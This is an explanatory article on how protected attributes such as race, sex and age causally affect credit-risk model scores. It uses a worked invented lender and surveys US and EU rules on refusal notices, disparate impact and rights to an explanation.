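# Measuring how applicant attributes cause the outputs of credit-risk models

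## Credit models, causes and a worked applicant

A credit-risk model takes an applicant's file and returns a score or a decision. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use these models to decide who may borrow, how much and at what price. When a lender refuses someone, the applicant may want to know whether age, sex, race or income made the difference. An auditor may ask the same about thousands of applicants at once, and the law in the United States and Europe obliges lenders to give some kind of answer. Approval and default rates provide evidence but can't settle these causal questions, so researchers use methods from causal inference, the study of how to use data to determine what a change would do.

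### From a file to a decision

In *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring*, Valdrighi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) sort the usual inputs into employment history (occupation, income), demographic data (age, marital status, education) and financial data (account balances, card use, bill payments). Scoring applicants on such attributes predates commercial computers. In 1941, Durand published a formula that rated applicants by adding up points. It gave points for each year of age from 20 to 50, for work in banking or government, and for owning a bank account or real estate, and it gave women more points than men. Lenders no longer score applicants on sex so openly. Valdrighi and colleagues dropped gender from all three of their training datasets because the law restricts its use.

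A credit-risk model usually outputs a probability of default. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the likelihood that a borrower defaults within a fixed period. The simplest way to compute it is logistic regression. The program multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to a constant to get a number z, and returns 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1. An output of 0.8 is an 80% risk of default.

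Logistic regression remains the reference model for regulators and much of the industry, though it is no longer the most accurate. For years the strongest benchmark was gradient boosting, which builds a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets and found that tabular foundation models had the best average results. Developers train these models in advance on large collections of mostly synthetic tables, and a lender can then use them without further fitting. Banks' practice lags behind these benchmarks. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks, which mainly used models built from decision trees and did not let any model go on learning after deployment.

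Between updates the model is a fixed function, so the same file always gets the same score, and an auditor who wants to explain a score can submit altered files and record what changes. A tabular foundation model computes its answer from the applicant's file and a table of past loans, so the auditor must also hold that table fixed. The inputs are also becoming harder to name. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, a family of models trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users and then adapted to credit scoring, among other tasks. In a model of that kind, a single input may be one word in the description of one card payment, so changing the applicant's income no longer means editing one cell.

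A lender turns the probability into a decision with a cutoff. Many lenders first convert it into a score on which higher is better, then approve every application at or above some value. The cutoff makes decisions coarser than scores, so an attribute can lower an applicant's score by thirty points without changing the decision, or by one point and change an approval to a denial.

### What predicts default, what causes it, and what causes the score

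People who ask why a lender refused an application often run three different questions together.

A credit model that predicts default well from past loans approximates P(Y | X), the probability of default Y among people whose files contain the values X. Anything correlated with default can improve the prediction, whatever the reason for the correlation. Past borrowers are a narrower population than applicants, since a lender learns about repayment only from the people it accepted. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that people without a banking history are poorly represented in such data.

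Economists have argued for decades about what in borrowers' lives causes them to default on mortgages. In one theory, borrowers walk away because they are underwater, meaning they owe more than the house is worth. In another, they default because of events such as losing a job. In the "double-trigger" theory, both have to occur. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, separated the theories by comparing underwater borrowers with a group who had no strategic reason to default. They attribute 70% of defaults by underwater borrowers to negative life events alone, 24% to the two causes in combination, and only 6% to negative equity alone, about a tenth of what earlier work had suggested. Negative equity could still help a scoring model predict default, because a regional slump, for example, lowers house prices and puts people out of work at the same time.

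The same variables can rank quite differently on the two questions. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, reanalysed an experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranked thirteenth among the variables that drove a model's predictions of how long people stayed unemployed, but second among those that accounted for differences in how much the bonus changed that duration. The second ranking concerns who responds to a bonus, so it does not show that acquiring a dependent would shorten anyone's unemployment. The difference between the rankings does show that a list of strong predictors is a poor guide to where a causal effect is large.

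The causes of a credit model's output depend on the program and its inputs. A refused applicant who asks "was it my age?" is asking about these causes. Suppose a programming error takes fifty points off the score of everyone whose surname begins with Z. The surname is then a cause of the score, even though it does not cause default and may not predict it either. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) formally treats an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output, whatever the causal relations among the corresponding features in the real world. Its smallest example is a function that returns the first of its two inputs and ignores the second, applied to data in which the two are always equal. The second input predicts the output perfectly in that data, but changing it alone does not change the output.

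Research on the reasons banks give for refusals now makes the same separation. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) distinguishes what a characteristic contributes to the fitted score from the additional information it supplies about default. In one of the paper's cases, the leading factor behind a score changes when the analyst compares the applicant with a different set of credit profiles, even though the applicant's record and the model stay the same. The statement "income lowered the score" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the income used for comparison.

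### An invented lender

Real credit models have dozens or thousands of inputs, and nobody knows the true equations for how applicants' lives produce them. This section therefore uses an invented lender with three inputs and known equations. The inputs are each applicant's group membership A, which is 0 or 1 and stands for a protected attribute (a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose use in credit decisions the law restricts or forbids); income I, in thousands; and debt ratio D, in percent. The lender approves applications that score 520 or more.

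| Variable | Equation | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 or 1, fixed outside the model | 1 |
| Income I (thousands) | I = 60 − 10A + u1 | 45 |
| Debt ratio D (percent) | D = 50 − 0.2I + u2 | 40 |
| Score S | S = 500 + 2I − 2D − 5A | 505 |

The applicant's score is 500 + 90 − 80 − 5 = 505, fifteen points short, and the lender refuses.

The terms u1 and u2 stand for everything else that affects income and debt, such as schooling, health, luck and financial help from family. This invented example assumes that they average zero and are unrelated to A and to each other, which may not be true in real data.

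The equation for S is the lender's own program, so the lender knows it exactly. It has no u term because the program adds nothing random. The equations for I and D describe the world the applicants come from, and outside an invented example somebody has to assume or estimate them. Default is not in the table, so one can ask what caused this applicant's score of 505 without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid.

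### The vocabulary of causes

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables may directly affect which others. For the invented lender, the arrows run from A to I, from I to D, and from each of A, I and D to S. There is no arrow from A to D because group membership affects the debt ratio only through income. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, stress that a causal graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, since a missing arrow rules out a direct influence, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be zero.

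The equations are more detailed than the arrows. A structural equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes and a term for unobserved influences, and it is read as an assignment from right to left. An income of 45 helps produce a debt ratio of 40, so rearranging the equation to put income on the left would be valid algebra but would falsely imply that the debt ratio causes income. Plečko and Bareinboim, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, define a structural causal model as a set of observed variables, a set of unobserved background variables, one function for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The invented lender's model is linear, meaning that each cause is multiplied by a constant. Lending research also uses linear models of this kind. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), for example,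 collects the constants in a matrix, where each entry gives the direct effect of one variable on another.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model. In the invented lender, do(I=70) replaces the equation for income with I = 70 and leaves the other equations unchanged, so everyone earns 70. Debt ratios and scores respond because income appears in their equations, but group membership stays the same because income does not cause it. Selecting the applicants who already earn 70 is different. If large values of u1 are rarer than small ones and the groups are of similar size, most of those applicants belong to group 0, since a member of group 0 needs a u1 of 10 to earn 70 and a member of group 1 needs 20. Their scores differ from other people's partly because they earn more and partly because fewer of them lose the five points for A. Selection therefore mixes the effect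 of income with the effect of group, which the intervention avoids by changing income alone and letting its effects follow.

The comparison among high earners is distorted by a confounder, group membership, which affects both income and score. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them move together when neither causes the other, or more than the causal link between them would. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) gives a loan example with the same structure, in which gender and age influence both the repayment period that people choose and the decision on their application. A raw comparison of short loans with long ones would therefore partly compare men with women and young people with old.

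A mediator is a variable through which an attribute affects the output. Income is a mediator between group and score, since membership of group 1 lowers income and lower income lowers the score. Whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder depends on the question. Income confounds the relation between debt ratio and score because it is a cause of both. Adjusting for income therefore removes a distortion when an analyst is studying the debt ratio, but it removes part of the effect being studied when the analyst is studying group membership.

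A counterfactual describes what would have happened to the same applicant had an attribute been different. Galhotra and colleagues show how this differs from an intervention on everybody. In their example, one can use data and the causal graph to determine what share of applications the lender would approve if every applicant chose to repay over 24 months. A counterfactual question is what share of the people whom the lender refused would have got their loan had they chosen 24 months. The refusal is evidence about these people's savings, employment or other attributes that counted against them, and the answer must take that evidence into account. The do-notation cannot express this because it describes a whole population after a change, without information about how each person fared before it.

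For the invented applicant, the counterfactual question is whether the score would have reached 520 if A had been 0 and u1 and u2 (schooling, health and luck) had stayed the same. An analyst could hold income at 45 or let it change with the group. These are different effects with different answers, so the analyst has to choose between them before calculating anything.

### Why deleting the attribute does not end its influence

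Removing group membership from the program is the simplest response to a worry about it. The "blind" version of the invented lender does this by dropping the term −5A, which leaves S = 500 + 2I − 2D. The applicant now scores 510, and the lender still refuses the applicant.

The deletion removes only the arrow from A to S, so two routes remain. Group membership still affects income, which enters the score both directly and through the debt ratio. In the blind version income is therefore a proxy, a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) separates the variable in the world from the feature given to the model. A feature may have no causal role in a prediction while the corresponding variable in the world still has one, through other variables downstream of it. An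 auditor who tests the blind lender by flipping A in the file will find no change. The test correctly shows that the program doesn't use A, but it doesn't measure the influence that reaches the score through income.

In practice, a lender that deletes a column usually also refits the model, which then draws some of the same information from the remaining inputs. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, calls the practice of excluding sensitive variables "largely obsolete" because a modern model with many correlated inputs can reconstruct the excluded information.

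Boddupalli (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, removed inputs in turn from a credit-risk model, using 1.34 million loans from the American online lender LendingClub. The first input removed was income, which is not a protected attribute, but the mechanism is the same. With income included, the model flagged 72.84% of the low-income borrowers who went on to default and only 55.98% of the high-income ones, a gap of 16.86 percentage points. Refitting without income cut the gap to 7.49 points. Much of the remaining gap came through the interest rate, which LendingClub had set when it made the loan and which was lower for richer borrowers. Removing the interest rate as well left a gap of 3.55 points, which Boddupalli attributes mainly to loan amount, since people with higher incomes borrow more. These results are strong evidence that other inputs can stand in for a missing one. However,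 they compare three different fitted models, so the drop from 16.86 to 7.49 points is not the effect of income on the output of any one of them.

Approval rates can differ substantially between groups even when a credit model does not use protected attributes. In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) fitted several models without sensitive attributes to 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. Under logistic regression, the approval rate of a group marginalised by ethnicity and social position was 0.67 times that of the comparison group. A neural network ranked applicants by risk more accurately, but the ratio fell to 0.58. Reweighting the data so that the marginalised group's good outcomes counted for more raised the ratio to 0.85 and slightly reduced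 accuracy.

The ratio of 0.67 measures an association rather than a causal effect, because it compares two different sets of people. Some of the gap may arise because being in the group lowers people's incomes, through schooling or hiring, and the model then penalises low income. Some may come from a confounder such as age. If the group is younger on average because of when its families arrived in the country, its members will have shorter credit histories, which would count against anyone of the same age. The ratio alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each source.

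Plečko and Bareinboim derive a formula for university admissions that shows why the size of a disparity does not reveal its cause. They model a case in which men were 14 percentage points more likely to be admitted than women, and the gap equals α + λβ. Here α is the direct advantage of being a man, λ is how much more often men apply to the science departments, and β is how much easier those departments are to get into. The gap is 14 points if α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, with no direct use of gender, but it is also 14 points if α = 0.14 and λ = 0, when the direct advantage accounts for all of it. More data on men's and women's overall admission rates would measure the gap more precisely but would not distinguish between these cases. The Southern European lender excludes sensitive attributes, which sets the direct term to zero but leaves open how the disparity came about. Chhun and colleagues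 treat whether it amounts to discrimination as a separate judgement about norms and context, which cannot be settled by measuring the disparity alone.

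## What the law requires a lender to explain

A lender must give some explanations whenever it refuses an applicant, and others only when an applicant or a public authority accuses it of discrimination and it has to defend a decision or policy. These laws seldom use the terms of causal inference, but most of them raise a causal question, which differs from law to law. An American refusal notice concerns the inputs that lowered one person's score, while a discrimination claim can concern a lending policy's effect on a whole group. European law gives people a right to learn how an automated system used their data, and the EU's highest court has suggested that a counterfactual might be a good way to tell them.

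### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

In 1974 Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. It also gave applicants the right to know the reasons for an adverse decision. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve Board wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011.

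A lender that takes "adverse action" must send the applicant either a statement of specific reasons or instructions for getting one. Adverse action covers refusing an application, closing an account, worsening the terms of an existing account and declining to raise a credit limit. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, sets a deadline of 30 days after the lender has all the information it normally considers. The lender must give the principal reasons, and these must describe factors it actually considered or scored. A lender breaks the rule if it gives "You did not reach our qualifying score" or its internal standards as the reason.

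A notice listing "income" and "debt ratio" would probably be enough for the invented lender. The lender would not have to say that an income of 45 was too low, or what income would have secured the loan, because lenders do not have to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. A lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The CFPB does not set a number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help.

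A lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. If the five points that the invented lender subtracts for membership of group 1 were among the principal reasons, the lender would have to disclose them too, and the notice would in effect admit discrimination. The requirement to give reasons was meant partly to deter discrimination. A federal appeals court reasoned in 1983 that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will hesitate to discriminate.

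The deterrent works only on factors that the program contains. The blind version of the lender has no group term, so its notice would list only income and debt ratio. The notice would be accurate, but the applicant would not learn from it how group membership had affected income.

Identifying which inputs lowered an applicant's score requires a comparison, and Regulation B gives lenders some choice of which to use. A lender that uses a scoring system may report the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average among people who scored at or just above the cutoff. It may also use the average among all applicants, or any method that gives substantially similar results. The two averages can rank the factors differently, so two lenders with the same model could lawfully give the same person different reasons. Neither method determines what change would have turned the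 refusal into an approval.

Many lenders combine a score with a human review, and the reasons they give must then come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the score was good enough but a loan officer refused the application, the lender must report what the officer weighed, even if the score already included the same facts. If the lender refused the application because of an automatic bar, such as one for a past bankruptcy, it must name that bar.

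The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that relies on a credit report to disclose that it used outside information. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that hurt it, or five when the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The statute's definition of key factors, quoted in CFPB (2024), is explicitly causal, since it requires them to be ranked by "their effect on the credit score". But these factors affected the credit agency's score, and the lender may have based its decision on something else, so listing them does not satisfy the ECOA duty. A lender that refused someone over unpaid debts must name the unpaid debts, not just report that it consulted a credit file.

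### The withdrawn circulars on complex algorithms

These rules date from a time when a scoring system was a table of points. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applies the same duty to lenders whose models are so complex that the lenders themselves can't tell why they refuse people. A lender may not use a complex model if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and it can't excuse itself by saying it doesn't understand its own methods. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that software that explains a complex model after the fact only approximates the model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may not be possible with more opaque models.

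In Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, the CFPB told lenders not to choose the nearest reason from Regulation B's checklist of sample reasons when the list lacks the true one. Suppose a model refuses someone because of their profession. The lender probably could not give "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as the reason, even if it believes that profession matters because it predicts future income. The profession changed the score, and the link to income is the lender's theory about default. Similarly, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to name the type of shop or the goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague.

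On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It said that it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so would reduce the burden on companies, that it was cutting back its enforcement, and that it did not think anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. It did not specifically criticize either circular's reading of the law in the notice. The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while its review continued.

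Withdrawing the circulars has a limited practical effect. They never bound lenders, since the Bureau issued them as statements of policy, and much of their text restates the regulation and its commentary, which remain in place. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group for borrowers, lists the rules on adverse action notices among the parts of Regulation B that later changes left intact (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, 2026). NCLC (2025) also advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. Lenders and applicants have lost the worked examples and the Bureau's explicit statement that a lender may not use a model it cannot explain. A court could reach the same conclusions from the requirement that reasons be specific and describe factors actually scored, but it would have to work them out itself.

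### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the 2026 rule

American discrimination law distinguishes between treating people differently because of a protected attribute (disparate treatment) and using a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification (disparate impact). The invented lender's original program treats members of group 1 differently by subtracting five points from their scores. The blind version treats everyone alike, but it may still refuse more of group 1 because they earn less.

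Until this year Regulation B recognised both doctrines. It called disparate impact the "effects test", after employment cases that began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements shut out more black applicants than white ones. Under the old commentary, a lending practice that disproportionately disadvantaged a protected group could be illegal even if the lender meant no harm. The lender's defence was that the practice met a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably achieve as well by less disparate means. An American plaintiff could have offered as the alternative a model like Alcarva's, which was reweighted and narrowed an approval gap but lost a little accuracy. The two sides would then have argued over whether it served the lender as well.

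In a disparate-impact claim, the suspected cause is the lender's practice and the effect is a gap between groups. The plaintiff has to tie the gap to a particular practice, but nobody has to establish why one group earns less than another. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing but spoke of a "robust causality requirement", so that a racial imbalance would not establish a case by itself. Intervening on the program is a good way to test whether a practice causes the gap. An analyst changes the practice, keeps the applicants the same, and counts how many people in each group get loans.

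CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removes the effects test. It took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the test. Under the new commentary, the Act covers neutral criteria only where they work as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

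The CFPB argues mainly from ECOA's wording. In *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court held that discrimination statutes cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's mindset, and when that reading fits the statute's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race, and the age discrimination law for employment forbids actions that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee. ECOA has no such phrase and forbids only discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. When the Federal Reserve Board put the effects test into Regulation B in 1977, it relied only on congressional committee reports, and the CFPB concluded that those reports could not make up for the missing wording in the statute.

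Opponents have a good reply based on another section of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. That section has no wording about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in the same 2015 case that it also covers disparate impact, and it is the closest provision to ECOA in both language and subject. The CFPB answers that the section is accompanied by an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if disparate-impact claims did not exist. ECOA's own exemptions excuse only what would otherwise be disparate treatment. This difference is real, but the argument relies heavily on the appraisers' exemption, which Congress added well after it passed the section, as the CFPB concedes in a footnote.

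The two sides also disagree about punitive damages. A court setting them under ECOA must consider how far the lender's violation was intentional, so opponents infer that some violations must be unintentional. The Bureau thinks the clause may only distinguish degrees of intent, including reckless disregard of the law. A 1976 Senate report is stronger evidence for the opponents. In it, the committee told courts and agencies that they were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. The Bureau acknowledges the report but gives it little weight because Congress votes on statutes, not committee reports.

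Lower courts have not settled whether ECOA covers disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions. Two more have assumed so without deciding. The NCLC describes the same record as fifty years of consistent authority, which is accurate for the regulators but overstates the consistency of the case law.

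The Bureau also had policy reasons. It feared that lenders trying to avoid liability would start considering race and sex when designing their policies, which ECOA exists to prevent and which might violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It worried that the effects test discouraged lenders from trying new methods, and mentioned that the burden on AI developers could hold back models that might widen access to credit. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) praises the rule as a disciplined return to the statute's text. Critics object that intention is the wrong thing to look for in a computer program. Americans for Financial Reform (2026), a coalition that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, gives automated underwriting algorithms as its first example of a neutral policy that harms protected groups.

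The critics have the stronger argument on this point. A model can produce a wide gap in approvals through proxies without anyone at the lender intending it, and a test of intent won't cover such a model. The Bureau doesn't really deny this, but it holds that Congress chose to leave such effects outside ECOA and that an agency can't change that.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May 2026, arguing that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the Bureau took shortcuts in making it. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule temporarily. On 29 October the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in the federal court for Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that this suit challenges all three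 changes. The NCLC is among the organisations representing the plaintiffs, so its legal analysis comes from lawyers for one side.

Courts need not defer to the Bureau's reading of ECOA, because the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). ECOA also lets individuals sue, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). A refused applicant can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim and ask the judge to reject the Bureau's reading.

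### What American lenders must still answer for

Disparate treatment remains illegal everywhere in the United States, and it includes choosing a neutral input because it stands in for race. Industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that a statistical imbalance alone can't prove disparate treatment, but the agency declined and left the question to the courts. It also declined to confirm that lenders may keep estimating their applicants' race or sex from other data to check their own decisions. Auditors may need those estimates because, outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about these characteristics, and an auditor with neither the data nor an estimate can't measure their effects.

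Applicants can also sue over racial discrimination under section 1981, an 1866 civil rights statute that forbids intentional discrimination in contracts. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs under that statute to show that they would not have suffered the loss but for their race, which is a counterfactual about one person. The blind version of the invented lender still refuses the applicant, so with income held fixed, group membership did not decide the outcome. However, the original version's five-point deduction is still unequal treatment, and the lender could still be liable because ECOA forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction.

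ECOA allows a credit-scoring system to consider age if the system is derived from data and "demonstrably and statistically sound". Regulation B forbids such a system to count age against applicants who are 62 or older. A lender may therefore truthfully tell a 25-year-old that age was a reason for denying credit without having broken the law.

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans, including second mortgages, home equity lines and home improvement loans. It covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, family status and disability, but not age. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. The NCLC notes that the claims would survive the repeal because they rest on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision.

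For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, the remaining law on disparate impact is mostly state law. Every state but Mississippi has a statute on credit discrimination. On the day the federal rule appeared, New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may break state law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also points to Illinois law and advises multistate lenders to keep monitoring for disparate impact. New Jersey's civil rights agency wrote the doctrine into its regulations in December 2025.

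Massachusetts has already applied it to a model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that Earnest's underwriting used the average default rate of the college an applicant had attended, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The college's default rate was the suspected proxy, and removing it from the model would be the causal intervention to test the claim.

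Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI came closer to creating a right to a causal explanation. It would have required a lender to give a refused consumer the principal reasons for the decision, including how and to what degree the AI system contributed to it. The legislature postponed the act in 2025, before any of those duties took effect.

### European rights to an explanation

The oldest of these rights in the European Union comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must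 let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also gives people who ask for it a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Lenders often buy their scores from credit agencies, so it was unclear which of them makes the decision. In one case, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, the main German agency. When that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it described its method only in outline and called the rest a trade secret. It argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which doesn't know how the score works, and not from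 the agency that calculated it.

The Court ruled on what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach that result. A formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

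In its judgment, the Court suggested that the Austrian court might find it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is closer to a counterfactual than anything in the American rules on notices, but it is only an example of what might satisfy Article 15, and the Court did not specify what should stay fixed while the data vary. The invented applicant would have needed an income of 52.5 for approval if the debt ratio stayed at 40, but only 51.25 if the ratio fell as income rose, as it does in the lender's equations. The first figure fits the judgment's wording better, since it refers to the data that the company took into account, but a borrower planning a pay rise would want the second.

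Consumer credit law now adds a right to an explanation that applies even when the decision isn't fully automated. Directive 2023/2225 has applied through national laws since 20 November 2026 and covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Where a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also respond and request a review. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant without delay and mention that it used automated processing. A bank whose staff sign off each refusal could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply to it, but the directive would still apply.

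The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Suppliers of such systems will have to manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that summer, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear whether this right has also been postponed until December 2027. The postponement concerns the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets out the duties for them. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, so on a literal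 reading it has begun to apply. But it covers only decisions made with high-risk systems, and the provision that makes a credit model high-risk has been postponed. A lender could reasonably argue that the right therefore covers no credit decisions until December 2027. This uncertainty matters less in practice because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and for most refused borrowers the GDPR or the credit directive will provide it.

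The GDPR generally forbids processing data on ethnicity, religion or health, though not on sex or age. The AI Act originally let suppliers of high-risk systems process the restricted data under strict safeguards when they needed it to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this exception to organisations that use AI systems, such as a bank that has bought its model, and to systems outside the high-risk class. The credit directive still bars this data from the creditworthiness assessment itself, so a lender may use ethnicity to audit a score but not to calculate it.

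European law also kept its version of the effects test. EU directives on race and on sex forbid a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage in access to services, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 contains the same doctrine, called indirect discrimination, but lets financial firms use age if they base their risk assessments on relevant and reliable information. UK data protection law has moved away from the EU's. Since February 2026 lenders have been freer to make fully automated decisions, provided they don't use sensitive data such as ethnicity. They must still tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and reach a human. British courts may take the two EU judgments into account but aren't bound by them.

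The table sets out the main duties, with the question that each puts to whoever has to analyse the model.

| Duty | Causal question | In force |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA notice, from lender to refused applicant | Which scored inputs did most to lower this applicant's score, against an average applicant? | Since the 1970s; the circulars on complex models lapsed on 12 May 2025 |
| FCRA disclosure, from lender to refused applicant | Which factors hurt the credit score, in order of effect? | Yes |
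| ECOA ban on disparate treatment, owed to all applicants | Did the lender treat the applicant differently because of a protected attribute or an intentional proxy? | Since 1974 for sex and marital status; wider since the 1976 act |
| ECOA effects test, owed to protected groups | Does a neutral practice cause a gap that a less disparate practice would reduce? | In Regulation B from 1977 to 21 July 2026; lawsuits pending |
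| Fair Housing Act, owed to home-loan applicants | Both of the discrimination questions above | Yes; Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015 |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h), from lender or credit agency to the person scored | How did the system use this person's data, and perhaps what change in the data would have altered the result? | Since 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, from lender to consumer | What did the automated processing contribute to the decision? | Since 20 November 2026 |
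| AI Act Article 86, from lender to affected person | What role did the system play in the decision? | 2 August 2026 on a literal reading; arguably 2 December 2027 |
| UK safeguards for automated decisions, from lender to applicant | None stated; the applicant can contest the decision | Current form since February 2026 |

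## Choosing which effect to measure

Membership of group 1 lowers the invented applicant's score by either 5 or 29 points, depending on which effect an analyst measures. The program itself deducts 5 points for membership. The 29 points also include those the applicant loses because membership lowers income. Researchers have defined several other effects, some of which behave differently for decisions than for scores.

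Below, a positive effect is the amount an applicant would gain by belonging to group 0 instead of group 1, and E[...] is an average over applicants.

### Changing the file and changing the person

Let S(a, i, d) be the score that the program returns for a file with group a, income i and debt ratio d. The input-only effect of group membership is

S(0, i, d) − S(1, i, d)

with i and d left as they stand in the file. For the applicant it is 510 − 505 = 5, and the lender still refuses. An auditor who has the program and the file can compute this without assuming anything about the world.

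The total effect lets income and debt respond. Let I(a) and D(a) be the income and debt ratio that an applicant would have as a member of group a, and let S(a) be the score that results, S(a, I(a), D(a)). The total effect is

E[S(0)] − E[S(1)]

In group 0, with the same schooling, health and luck, the applicant would earn 55 instead of 45. The extra income would cut the debt ratio from 40 to 38, and the score would be 500 + 110 − 76 = 534, so the lender would approve. Because the equations are linear, every applicant would gain the same 29 points, so the average gain is also 29.

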